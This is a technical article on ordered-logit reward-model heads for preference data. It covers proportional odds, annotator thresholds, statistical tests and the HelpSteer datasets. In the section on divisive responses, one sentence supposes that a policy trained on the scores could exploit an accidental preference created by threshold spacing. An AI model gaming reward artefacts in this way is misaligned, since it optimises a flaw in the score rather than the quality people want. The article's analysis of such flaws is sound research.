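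Suppose the analogy triples the odds of a 5 for the response in the table and leaves the other odds unchanged. The probability of a 5 rises from 0.154 to 0.354, and the probability of a 4 falls by the same amount. If the thresholds stay fixed, the best-fitting score rises from 0.8 to about 1.15. The model then predicts a 5 with probability 0.21, which is too low, and a grade above 3 with probability 0.54, which is too high because the true probability is still 0.45. The improved response still ranks above the original, as it should, because the analogy didn't lower the probability of exceeding any grade.

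Ranking becomes a problem when features act at different ends of the scale. Suppose another version of the answer has no analogy but fixes an error, which triples the odds of avoiding a 1. This cuts the proportion of 1s from 5.7% to 2.0%, but it raises the fitted score only to about 0.83. The ordered logit therefore ranks the version with the analogy higher. This is reasonable if a 5 is worth much more than a 4, but not if the developer mainly wants to avoid terrible answers, and a single score can't reflect both priorities.

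### Noise that varies by prompt

Annotators may judge an arithmetic answer quite precisely but vary widely in how they judge a poem. If the error on a prompt is τ times as large as usual, the log odds become (s − ζₖ)/τ, so the lines for noisy prompts are flatter and closer together.

For example, two responses could both have quality 0.8, one to a prompt with ordinary noise and the other to a prompt with twice as much.

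| | P(above 1) | P(above 2) | P(above 3) | P(above 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.943 | 0.786 | 0.450 | 0.154 |
| Double noise | 0.802 | 0.657 | 0.475 | 0.299 |

The noisy prompt produces about twice as many 5s and more than three times as many 1s. No single score can match both rows.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on ordinal regression in human-computer interaction research, lists equal noise and proportional odds as separate assumptions, but says proportional odds should hold if conditions change the latent quantity's position and not its spread. Williams, in *Interpreting and using heterogeneous choice and generalized ordered logit models*, warns that wrongly assuming equal noise biases an ordinal model's estimates, but not those of ordinary least squares.

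In a reward model, the bias pulls scores on noisy prompts toward the middle of the scale. A response of quality 4 to the noisy prompt would score about 3.1, lower than a response of quality 3.5 to an ordinary prompt. But if the noise depends only on the prompt, the responses to any one prompt remain stochastically ordered, so their ranking doesn't change. This is enough to pick the best of several candidates, but not to filter a dataset by an absolute cut-off. If the noise also depends on the response, for instance because long answers are harder to judge, even responses to the same prompt can be ranked in the wrong order.

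*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and two other preference datasets differ substantially in how evenly the votes split. Training a head on a mixture of datasets may therefore combine several levels of noise. Vote splits alone don't show how much the noise varies, though, because votes also split more evenly when the two responses are closer in quality.

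### Annotators with different thresholds

A strict annotator and a lenient one can agree about quality and still give different grades. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' mean scores for aesthetic quality, on a scale of 1 to 5, ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that the share of each annotator's scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Strictness could explain the range of means, but the range in the share of extreme scores suggests that some annotators also space their thresholds much more closely than others.

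Williams points out that a uniform shift in thresholds is compatible with proportional odds. If one group's thresholds are all half a point higher, a model that takes group membership as an input can subtract half a point from that group's scores. The assumption fails if the groups share some thresholds but not others.

The basic ordinal head doesn't take the annotator's identity as an input, so even a uniform shift in thresholds between annotators causes a small violation. Suppose half the annotators have thresholds 2 points below the average and the other half 2 points above. For each annotator, adding 2 to the score multiplies the odds of exceeding a threshold by e², or about 7.4. In the pooled grades, the factor is about 2.9 if the score starts at the average threshold and 5.4 if it starts 2 points above. The same increase in score therefore multiplies the pooled odds by different factors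 at different thresholds.

If developers assign annotators at random, this damages only the probabilities. Responses of equal quality face the same mixture of annotators and have the same distribution of grades, and a better response still has stochastically higher grades. (With only a few annotators per response, the luck of the draw adds noise to the ratings.)

Assignment isn't always random, however. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a separate vendor annotated the multilingual pairs. If a vendor like this rated single responses and set every threshold one point higher, the network could learn to give every multilingual response a score one point lower. The head would then score multilingual responses too low relative to English ones, but a test of proportional odds would not detect the error because the grades would still satisfy the assumption.

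It can also be hard to tell whether annotators have different thresholds or the thing they rate varies more. Williams describes a health survey in which women were less likely than men to report either poor or very good health. Women might avoid extreme answers, or men's health might vary more. Tutz and Berger (2020), in *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable*, account for both possibilities with one extra term that spreads the thresholds apart or draws them together. They fitted the model to a survey of 2,225 people in and around Naples, who rated how safe they felt in the streets from 1 to 10. The extra term improved significantly on the ordered logit, and allowing separate effects at every threshold brought no significant further improvement.

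### Divisive responses

Some responses get both top and bottom grades because annotators want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotations from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. In 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of the MultiPref pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. Another asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refuses the request while the other welcomes it. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to individual taste and underspecified prompts, and argue that reward models should not treat them as simple noise.

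Studies of ratings reach a similar view. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) measures polarisation with an index that reaches 1 when half the annotators choose the low end of the scale and half choose the high end. Wang, He and colleagues argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) that ratings of one response can form several clusters. They trained a head that can represent these clusters and found that its predictions became more clustered as annotators disagreed more.

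In an ordered logit with the example's thresholds, a response that every annotator grades 3 and a response that half grade 1 and half grade 5 have the same best-fitting score, 0.25, which is the middle of the scale. At that score the model predicts about 10% 1s and 10% 5s, but the true figures are 0% each for the first response and 50% each for the second. An ordered logit can produce peaks at both ends if its middle bands are narrow enough, but it then predicts the same two peaks for every mediocre response with that score.

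The ranking can change too. Suppose that annotators are generally reluctant to award a 5, so that the top threshold is at 4 instead of 2.5. The response that everyone grades 3 keeps its score of 0.25, but the divisive one rises to 1.0, the boundary between grades 3 and 4, although neither response has changed and both still have an average grade of 3. The divisive response scores higher because a 5 is now evidence of exceptional quality, while a 1 counts for no more than before. Whether to prefer a response that half its readers love and half hate is a decision about values, but here the preference is an accidental result of the threshold spacing. A policy trained on the scores might learn to exploit this.

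### Equal spacing, symmetry and the logistic link

Proportional odds is easy to confuse with three other assumptions. Christensen's *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* treats relaxed proportional odds, structured thresholds and the choice of link as separate options in the same software, which helps show how they differ.

Proportional odds does not require the thresholds to be equally spaced. The thresholds in the example are 1.5 apart, but if the top one moved to 4, the gap above the lowest line would widen and the lines would still be parallel, so proportional odds would still hold. A reward model that learns its thresholds therefore avoids the equal steps of scalar regression but still assumes proportional odds.

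Symmetry of the thresholds around zero applies only to graded comparisons. The asymmetric version that Afsharrad and colleagues train frees all six thresholds, but the reward difference still has the same slope at every threshold. Comparing the symmetric and asymmetric versions can't show whether proportional odds holds, because both assume it.

The link function determines the scale on which the lines are parallel. An ordered probit has parallel lines on the probit scale, but, as Williams notes, it doesn't have proportional odds. Raising a probit score by 0.5 multiplies the odds of exceeding a threshold by about 2.2 if the probability started at 50% and by about 3.1 if it started at 2.3%. Tutz and Berger explain that in all cumulative-link models, the difference between two inputs on the link's scale is the same at every threshold.

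An ordered logit can therefore fail the strict assumption because the errors aren't logistic, even though a single score still shifts every threshold equally on some other scale. This can happen when grades are pooled from strict and lenient annotators whose thresholds differ by a constant. Such violations distort the probabilities but keep the stochastic ordering. The failure is more serious when no single number determines the distribution of grades, as with divisive responses. Walker (2016), in *On Generalizing Cumulative Ordered Regression Models*, argues that relaxing proportionality gives up the ability to reduce the problem to cuts along a single line. Developers need some such reduction because reinforcement learning ultimately requires one number per response.

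### Bradley-Terry has only one threshold

Bradley-Terry can't violate proportional odds because a win-or-lose label has two grades and therefore one threshold, so there is no second slope that could differ from the first. Williams and Quiroz (2019) observe in *Ordinal Regression Models* that with two categories, even the model that allows a different slope at every threshold is the same as binary logistic regression.

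The Bradley-Terry model still assumes a single score. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, so the model can't represent a cycle in which each response usually beats the next. Like the ordered logit, it can't distinguish a pair that annotators find equally good from one where half of them strongly prefer each response. In both cases the win rate is 50% and the reward difference is zero.

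Bradley-Terry also assumes a common noise scale, but a reward model can fit the data well even when this assumption fails. If annotators are twice as noisy on poems as on other prompts, the probability of a win on a poem is σ(Δ/2), where Δ is the difference in quality. A network can fit this exactly by halving its reward differences on poems, though a difference of 1 then means something different for poems than for other prompts. An ordered logit can't fit the poems this way, because it would also have to halve their thresholds, which are shared with every other prompt. If annotators do use the same thresholds throughout, graded comparisons can therefore reveal differences in noise that win-or-lose labels can't.

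## Does preference data satisfy the assumption?

Preference data probably does not satisfy the assumption exactly. A clearer explanation or a corrected error is unlikely to multiply the odds by the same factor at every threshold, and the difference will show up in a large enough dataset. The more important questions are how large the departures are and whether they affect what the developer wants from the model. Several statistical tests for departures from proportional odds apply to reward models with little change.

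### The standard tests

The simplest check is to fit the separate logistic regressions described earlier, one for each threshold, and compare their slopes. Williams made a comparison of this kind using a survey of 2,123 people in Britain, who said how strongly they agreed that the government should reduce differences in income. In an ordered logit, the coefficient for women relative to men was 0.096, which was not statistically significant. When Williams let the coefficient vary by threshold, it was 0.48 at the lowest, then 0.30, 0.22 and −0.18. Women were less likely than men to disagree strongly but also less likely to agree strongly, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the single coefficient.

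The usual formal check is the Brant test, introduced in *Assessing Proportionality in the Proportional Odds Model for Ordinal Logistic Regression* (Brant, 1990). It tests whether the slopes from the separate regressions differ by more than sampling error would explain. In Williams's invented example with odds ratios of 3, 1.5 and 1.3, the test statistic is 40.3, well above the 6.0 threshold for rejecting the assumption at the 5% level with two degrees of freedom.

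A likelihood-ratio test instead fits two whole models, the ordered logit and a model with a free slope at every threshold, and compares how well they fit the data. In the same example, adding gender improves the fit by 36.4 with a single slope and by 80.1 with free slopes. The test statistic is the difference, 43.6. In another, more extreme example from Williams, the men divide evenly among the four answers, while the women divide 100, 400, 400 and 100. The ordered logit's slope is then exactly zero, as if men and women answered alike, but free slopes improve the fit by 202.7.

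The score test requires fitting only the ordered logit, and it calculates how quickly the fit would start to improve if the slopes could vary. SAS, the statistical software company, says its version tests all the predictors at once. In *polr (MASS): score test for proportional odds model*, a thread on an R mailing list, the biostatistician Frank Harrell calls the test anti-conservative, meaning it rejects a true assumption too often, and recommends graphs instead.

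| Test | Models to fit | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Separate binary fits | One logistic regression per threshold | The slopes themselves |
| Brant | One logistic regression per threshold | Differences in slopes against their sampling error |
| Likelihood ratio | Ordered logit and free-slope model | How well the two models fit |
| Score | Ordered logit only | How fast the fit would improve if slopes could vary |

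When a test rejects the proportional odds assumption, the result doesn't show why the assumption failed. Williams notes that one variable out of a dozen can make the whole model fail the test. In the British survey, gender stopped violating the assumption after Williams added measures of political ideology and perceived place in society, although missing answers also made the sample smaller.

### Large samples reject small departures

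Sampling error shrinks as a dataset grows, but a real difference in slopes does not, so a test on a large enough sample will reject the assumption however small the difference is. In *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, Harrell (2022) simulates two groups graded on a three-grade scale and finds that the difference between the log odds ratios at the two thresholds has a variance of about 4.67/n, where n is the size of each group. Suppose the true odds ratios differ by 5%, a gap of 0.049 on the log scale. With 100 people per group, the standard error is 0.22, too large to detect the gap, but with 20,000 per group it falls to 0.015, less than a third of the gap. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 pairs, so a developer who split it into two equal groups would be roughly in the second case.

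A test can reject proportional odds even when the odds ratios differ only slightly across thresholds. In *Body roundness index and self-reported oral health among US adults*, each additional point on an index of body shape multiplied the odds of reporting worse oral health by 1.065, 1.077, 1.078 and 1.099 at the four thresholds. The test rejected proportional odds (P = 0.011), but few readers would draw different conclusions from odds ratios of 1.07 and 1.10.

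In small samples, by contrast, the test can miss a large violation. Williams's example had 2,000 people and a Brant statistic of 40.3. With 100 people in the same proportions, the statistic would be about 2. Slopes estimated separately at each threshold also vary a lot by chance in small samples. Harrell simulated trials of 210 patients in which the true odds ratio was 0.3 at all six thresholds, and in one trial the estimates ranged from 0.26 to 1.00. A developer who plotted those estimates might wrongly conclude that the assumption was violated.

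### When a violation matters

Harrell (2020), in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal*, argues that researchers worry too much about the assumption. When it fails, the ordered logit's odds ratio is still a kind of average of the odds ratios at the separate thresholds. It also closely tracks the concordance probability, the chance that a random member of one group has a higher grade than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Harrell's example is a study of 219 cancer patients, some of whom took the drug cisplatin, with nausea graded on six levels. The data violate proportional odds, yet the ordered logit implies a concordance probability of 0.646, and the value calculated directly from the data is 0.647.

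This is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which of two responses tends to get higher grades. But Harrell fits the thresholds to the two groups being compared, while a reward model shares its thresholds across the whole dataset, so it can rank one response above another even when neither tends to get higher grades. In the earlier example of a response that everyone grades 3 and one that annotators split between 1 and 5, the concordance probability is one half, yet the divisive response scored higher with the top threshold at 4.

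Harrell acknowledges that a serious violation greatly affects estimates for individual grades. A treatment can improve most outcomes and still increase deaths, in which case an overall odds ratio would give the wrong direction for the effect on mortality. Similarly, a change in the style of a response could earn more 4s and 5s but also more 1s. A developer who uses the head to estimate the risk of a terrible response needs the assumption to hold especially at the lowest threshold.

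When one feature violates the assumption, the estimates for other features can still be accurate. In another of Harrell's simulations, one variable tripled the odds at the three lower thresholds and cut them to a third at the three upper ones. With 50,000 simulated patients, the ordered logit still estimated the treatment's effect at −0.93, compared with a true value of −1 and an estimate of −0.98 from a model that allowed for the violation. But Harrell balanced the variable across the treatment groups. The features of a response are rarely balanced (longer answers might be correct more often, for example), so a violation by one feature is more likely to distort the estimate for another.

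Some error from a common slope is also tolerable because free slopes, though less biased, are noisier. Each free slope relies on a yes-or-no split of the grades. For a dataset of 148 patients, Harrell calculates that the common odds ratio is typically the more accurate estimate at a given threshold if it is within a factor of about 1.5 of the truth. On the log scale, this margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With 100 times as much data, the factor would be about 1.04, so noise is a weaker reason to prefer a common slope for developers with large preference datasets.

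### How to test a reward model

A reward model's head is a linear layer, so if a developer freezes the rest of the network, the ordinal head becomes a conventional ordered logit. Its features are the numbers in the network's final representation, or the differences between two responses' numbers if the data are graded comparisons. The standard tests then apply, but there are too many features to test them all. With seven grades, testing a feature requires six slopes instead of one, so testing a representation of 4,096 numbers would add 20,480 parameters. A more practical approach is to start with the latent score and add a few features that the developer can name.

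The data should come from prompts that the network did not train on, because a network that has partly memorised its training grades will separate them better than it separates new ones. The developer then needs to divide these prompts in two, using one part to fit the slopes and the other to compare the models. Dividing by row would be a mistake, because copies of the same pair of responses could end up in both parts. Khorasani and colleagues count 36,299 untied training rows in HelpSteer3 but only 22,756 prompts, of which 22,112 have just one distinct pair of responses, so many rows must be repeats.

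On the first part, the developer fits a logistic regression at each threshold k:

log odds(z > k) = aₖ + bₖs + cₖx

Here s is the latent score and x is a named feature, such as the response's length or whether it refuses the request. For comparisons, both are differences between the two responses. Proportional odds requires bₖ and cₖ each to be constant across thresholds. If every bₖ is 0.7, the scores are poorly calibrated because they are too spread out, but the assumption still holds. It also holds if every cₖ is 0.2, although the score then gives the feature too little weight.

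Leaving out x would make the test simpler but much weaker. If one feature matters mostly at the bottom of the scale and another mostly at the top, their effects can cancel out in the slopes for the score. In the earlier example, a memorable analogy tripled the odds of a 5 and left the other odds unchanged, and the fitted score rose by 0.35. For responses like that one, cₖ for "contains an analogy" would be about −0.35 at the three lower thresholds, where the higher score overstates the odds, and +0.75 at the top one.

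Even this test can miss violations. The network learned its representation while producing a single score, so it may have discarded information useful at only one threshold. Features from the original language model, or hand-labeled features, avoid this problem.

To get confidence intervals, the developer can resample whole prompts with replacement, refit all the regressions on each resample, and record the differences between slopes. Resampling whole prompts accounts for the similarity of annotations on the same prompt. Refitting the regressions together captures the correlation between the slopes' errors, which arises because every annotation contributes to every threshold. With graded comparisons, the slopes at ζₖ and ζ₋ₖ should match if presentation order has no effect, so a seven-grade scale gives only three distinct slopes to compare.

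Last, the developer should compare the models' log loss on the second part of the data. Harrell recommends a split like this when the sample is large enough. With only 148 patients, Harrell instead used AIC, which penalises extra parameters, and it favoured the ordered logit over both looser models. The developer should refit the ordered logit's thresholds and slopes on the first part, using the same features as the free-slope model. Otherwise, the free-slope model would get credit for correcting the score's scale. The free-slope model also needs a check for impossible predictions. Okuno and Harada point out that free slopes can make a grade of at most 2 more probable than a grade of at most 3.

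The developer can keep the ordered logit if free slopes barely reduce the log loss, even if the slopes differ significantly. But log loss is an average, so a rare grade contributes little to it. A developer who cares most about 1s should also compare how often each model predicts a 1 with how often annotators give one.

The test should use individual annotations where they exist, because combining votes can itself create a violation. Suppose three annotators with identical thresholds each satisfy the assumption, and the label records whether most of them put the response above a threshold. Raising the score by 1 multiplies each annotator's odds by 2.7. For the majority, the factor depends on the starting score, and is 4.6 at the threshold and 5.3 one point above it. The HelpSteer labels are rounded averages, and averaging also changes how the odds respond to the score.

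### Two annotators, one violation

Pooled grades can violate proportional odds even when each annotator's grades satisfy it. Suppose two annotators use three grades, and both have a lower threshold of −1. The first annotator's upper threshold is 1, while the second, who is reluctant to give the top grade, has an upper threshold of 4. They grade many responses, some with a latent score of 0 and others with a score of 2.

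| | Odds above grade 1, s = 0 | s = 2 | Factor | Odds above grade 2, s = 0 | s = 2 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 2.72 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 7.4 |
| Second annotator | 2.72 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 0.018 | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 2.72 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 4.4 |

For each annotator, the better responses have 7.4 times the weaker responses' odds of a grade above each threshold. In the pooled grades, the factor at the upper threshold is only 4.4, because pooling averages the annotators' probabilities rather than their odds. The pooled probability of a top grade is 0.14 for the weaker responses and 0.43 for the better ones, which gives odds of 0.17 and 0.74.

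These annotators agree completely about quality, but given enough data, a test on their pooled grades would reject the assumption. A developer might mistake this for evidence that quality has more than one dimension. Because only the upper threshold differs between annotators, adding the annotator's identity as an ordinary feature wouldn't fix the problem. The developer would have to let the annotator's coefficient vary by threshold, or run the test separately for each annotator.

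Real annotators probably differ at least this much, as the aesthetic ratings described earlier suggest. If so, pooled ratings will often violate proportional odds, even when a single score is enough to describe quality.

### Strength labels in HelpSteer3

The closest evidence from reward-model data addresses the more basic question of whether preference strength carries any information. Khorasani and colleagues audited the individual annotations in HelpSteer3 by holding out one annotator's judgment of a pair and predicting it from the others. They kept only cases with at least three judgments in which all the remaining annotators preferred the same response. They averaged those annotators' strengths, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and recorded whether the held-out annotator also chose that response.

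| Average strength of the others | Held-out judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

On about 2,500 prompts reserved for development, agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32, from resampling whole prompts). The gap was similar, at 4.20 points, in a separate and larger set of 57,566 judgments.

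The perfect agreement is suspicious, though. People rarely agree 3,929 times out of 3,929, even about clear cases. A likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest annotations for each pair when they prepared the HelpSteer labels. When two annotators strongly prefer one response, a vote for the other is the most likely to be dropped. The audit has 2.9 judgments per pair, which suggests that it used only the annotations left after this selection. If so, the true agreement rates are lower, and the selection could also account for part of the gap. The selection would also distort a test of proportional odds, because the ordered logit describes independent judgments, not ones chosen for being similar.

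Khorasani and colleagues write that the audit "establishes neither equal cardinal spacing nor confidence calibration", and that it can't distinguish a larger difference in quality from a difference that is larger only relative to the noise. The audit doesn't test proportional odds either. An ordered logit predicts that agreement rises with strength, but so does almost any model in which stronger grades indicate a clearer winner, including one with a different slope at every threshold. The result does give developers a reason to keep the strength grades.

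### Comparing strength only within an annotator

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that annotators express preference strength in the same way. It infers strength from indirect signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Some annotators are quicker than others, so the method compares signals only within a group, such as the judgments of a single annotator.

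Within each group, ResponseRank orders the comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model so that its reward differences follow the same order. It also adds an artificial item with a difference of zero at the bottom of the list, which pushes the preferred response's reward above the other's. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss. The signal only has to rise or fall consistently with strength inside each group, so the method doesn't require shared thresholds or proportional odds.

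Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they multiplied the response times in each group by a random factor to imitate faster and slower annotators. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so it came from the information in the times. Within-group comparison can therefore work when groups differ in a known way, but the experiment didn't measure how much human annotators differ in their use of "slightly better", because it built in the differences and used response times instead of stated grades. The same idea could apply to grades, but a developer would need to know who gave each one.

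Separating annotators would not help if they were judging different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each can be consistent, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend psychometric methods that check whether groups interpret an item the same way. Each annotator's grades could separately pass a test of proportional odds, and a reward model trained on the pooled grades would still produce a score that matches neither annotator's idea of helpfulness.

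## What do learned thresholds say about the distance between grades?

The gap between two thresholds measures their distance relative to the random error in annotators' judgments, not their distance in quality. An ordered logit fixes the standard deviation of this error at about 1.81, so a gap of 3.6 is about two standard deviations.

Suppose two teams of annotators start using "slightly better", "better" and "much better" at the same differences in quality, but the second team's judgments are half as noisy. If a head trained on the first team's labels learns thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, a head trained on the second team's labels will learn 2, 4 and 6. The amount of noise changes the thresholds but not their ratios, so only the ratios can be compared between heads.

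The width of a band also limits how probable its grade can be. For a band of width w, the highest possible probability is tanh(w/4), which is 0.24 for a width of 1, 0.46 for 2 and 0.76 for 4. A wide band therefore means the model predicts that annotators will agree on that grade for at least some responses.

A study outside reward modelling shows how the unit of noise affects the thresholds. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, fitted eight models to the same health survey to predict a depression score from 0 to 12. The first threshold ranged from −1.87 to −1.00, because the zero point is arbitrary when people rate one thing at a time, but the gap between the first and second thresholds ranged only from 1.13 to 1.18. The distance from the first threshold to the eleventh was 8.65 to 8.79 in the six models that used personal characteristics, and 8.48 and 8.56 in the two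 that did not. Those two predicted less accurately, so they left more variation as noise, and the same distance is a smaller number when the unit of noise is larger. The last gap varied much more than the first, from 1.14 to 1.63, probably because few people report nearly every symptom.

### Thresholds from grade counts alone

A head can learn plausible thresholds without learning anything about the responses. If every reward difference is zero, the probability of grade k or lower is just σ(threshold), so each threshold is the log odds of a grade at or below it:

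threshold = log(share of grades below it / share above it)

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report how often each response won, how often it won slightly, and the mean and standard deviation of the grades, where positive grades favour the second response. These figures determine the share of each of the seven grades, apart from rounding.

| Grade | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
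|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 8.3% | 13.4% | 14.8% | 21.9% | 18.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| Share at or below | 8.3% | 21.7% | 36.5% | 58.4% | 76.9% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Threshold above the grade | −2.40 | −1.28 | −0.55 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 2.40 | none |

Afsharrad and colleagues plot how their thresholds change during training but don't report the final values, and they don't compare the spacing with Llama 2's margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The counts allow a rough comparison. Averaging the two sides gives symmetric thresholds, which can be compared with those Agresti fitted to the typewriter ribbons.

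| | ζ₁ | ζ₂ | ζ₃ | Ratio | "Better" band ÷ "slightly better" band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced margins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 : 2 : 3 | 1.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, counts only | 0.45 | 1.24 | 2.40 | 1 : 2.8 : 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Agresti's ribbons, fitted | 0.37 | 0.83 | 2.40 | 1 : 2.2 : 6.5 | 3.4 |

Agresti's grades had different names, so the last column compares bands by position. Neither dataset supports even spacing. In both, the second band is wider than the first, so margins of 1, 2 and 3 probably put "much better" too close to "better".

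However, the counts depend on which responses the developer chose to compare. If more of the pairs had come from evenly matched models, annotators would have given more grades near zero, and all the thresholds in the first table would have moved outward. A trained network should partly correct for this by giving those pairs smaller reward differences. The network also stretches the scale. If its reward differences have a standard deviation of 2, the thresholds must be about one and a half times as far apart to reproduce the same counts.

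Even the ratios depend partly on the developer's choices. Replacing the logistic function with the normal distribution changes the 1.4 in the table to 1.3. The penalty on squared thresholds also changes the ratio. When this penalty is added to the average loss per pair with a weight λ of 0.1, the best thresholds for these counts shrink to 0.21, 0.58 and 1.05. The outermost threshold falls by more than half, and the ratio of the two bands again falls to about 1.3. Afsharrad and colleagues chose λ separately for each model and dataset, so a difference in spacing between two of their heads may come from the penalty.

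### Annotators, instructions and data processing

The wording of the grades affects where the thresholds fall. HelpSteer2 had a rule that annotators could not use "slightly better" when responses differed in correctness. Without it, they would presumably have graded some pairs that differed by a small factual error "slightly better" instead of "better", which would widen the first band and narrow the second.

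The same wording can also produce different counts of each grade, as it did for the two HelpSteer3-Preference vendors. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations, different training and easier multilingual prompts, but neither is enough by itself. Scale AI, whose HelpSteer3 annotators favoured stronger grades, also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference, where the grades peak at 0. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, but so did the coding prompts, whose grades peak near −2 and +2. A head trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference learns one set of thresholds for both vendors' grades.

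Layout can also matter, at least for AI raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine language models to rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. When they reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next grade up fell by a factor of 1.84. This is equivalent to raising all the thresholds by 0.61, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

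Data processing probably has a larger effect on the gaps. For each HelpSteer2 pair, Wang and colleagues kept only the three annotations closest to each other, and they dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. These steps raised agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.489 to 0.843. If kappa is roughly the share of variance that annotators have in common, the noise in a single annotation fell by a factor of about 2.4 relative to the real differences between pairs. Gaps measured in units of that noise would more than double, even though no annotator changed a verdict. Averaging the three annotations reduces the noise further.

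The processing also determines what grade 0 means. The form has no 0, so three grades that include both signs but differ by no more than two points must each be −1 or +1. When three annotations produce a 0, then, all three annotators called one response "slightly better" but disagreed about which one. The width of the zero band reflects a rounding rule. If Wang and colleagues had used the majority grade instead, these pairs would have received −1 or +1, and the band would have disappeared.

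### How the thresholds moved during training

Afsharrad and colleagues tracked the thresholds of a symmetric head on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on HelpSteer3 with three penalty weights. With no penalty, the thresholds grew throughout training, the outer ones most. On evaluation data, the rewards of preferred and rejected responses also moved steadily apart. With λ = 0.1 the thresholds converged gradually, and with λ = 1 they converged within the first 100,000 steps. (Eight passes through about 40,000 pairs in batches of 64 come to only about 5,000 updates, so a "step" here must be something else. If it is one pair, the thresholds settled in about two and a half passes.)

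With either penalty, the rewards stayed bounded. On evaluation data, preferred responses scored roughly 0 to 2 and rejected ones −1 to −2.

The inner thresholds settled before the outer ones in every run. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise moderate preferences before extreme ones. A simpler explanation is the way they compute the thresholds. Each outer threshold is the innermost threshold plus the gaps between them, so ζ₃ generally can't settle until ζ₁ and both gaps have. A developer could test which explanation is right by repeating the run with the thresholds trained directly.

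With λ = 0.1, the thresholds stayed nearly constant for long periods and then jumped, with the outer ones moving furthest. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret each jump as the discovery of a better way to separate the grades. The jumps could also come from memorisation. A network that sees the same pairs eight times may become abruptly more confident when a new pass begins, and the thresholds would then spread out to match. The model got about 85% of grades exactly right in training and 55% in validation, which is consistent with memorisation. If memorisation is the cause, the jumps should line up with the start of each pass.

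The rewards were less reliable during the jumps, so Afsharrad and colleagues excluded checkpoints from those periods when they chose which models to evaluate. This is reasonable for getting a usable model, but it makes the thresholds look more stable than they were. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary point could stop while the thresholds are still jumping.

These results come from one base model, one dataset and one random seed. They show that thresholds can keep growing without a penalty, which the theorem on scale had already made plausible, and that a penalty can stop them. They don't show whether a second run would converge to the same ratios. Learned spacing is meant to replace numbers chosen by hand, so a few repeated runs would be a useful check.

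### Are the thresholds symmetric?

The symmetric head scored higher than the asymmetric one in ten of twelve comparisons, across three base models, two training sets and two benchmarks. The average advantage was 3.5 percentage points. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric.

The benchmarks are a weak test of symmetry because they use only the rewards, not the thresholds. More direct tests would be to train the asymmetric head and check whether its six thresholds mirror each other, or to compare how well the two heads predict new grades, but Afsharrad and colleagues report neither.

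The paper also describes the symmetric head as less prone to overfitting because it has three fewer parameters. But three extra parameters are unlikely to cause overfitting on 8,677 training pairs. The difference may have more to do with optimisation. In the asymmetric version, changing one gap moves every threshold above it, and nothing keeps the middle band centred on zero. With one seed per configuration, some of the symmetric head's advantage could also be luck.

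Symmetric thresholds may reveal little about human psychology, because an asymmetry would only mean that annotators treat the two positions differently. A developer could guarantee symmetry, however biased the annotators were, by swapping the two responses in a random half of the pairs and reversing the sign of the grade.

The HelpSteer2 grades slightly favour the second response, which won 41.6% of the comparisons, against 36.5% for the first. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often, or that annotators favour what they read last. Either should shift all six thresholds by a similar amount. But in the table of counts, the midpoint between matching thresholds is −0.11 for the inner pair, −0.04 for the next and about 0 for the outer pair, so most of the imbalance is in the "slightly better" grades. One explanation is that annotators who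 saw no difference, and had no option to say so, tended to pick the second response. A symmetric head can't represent this imbalance, but the effect is small. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average grade is almost exactly zero.

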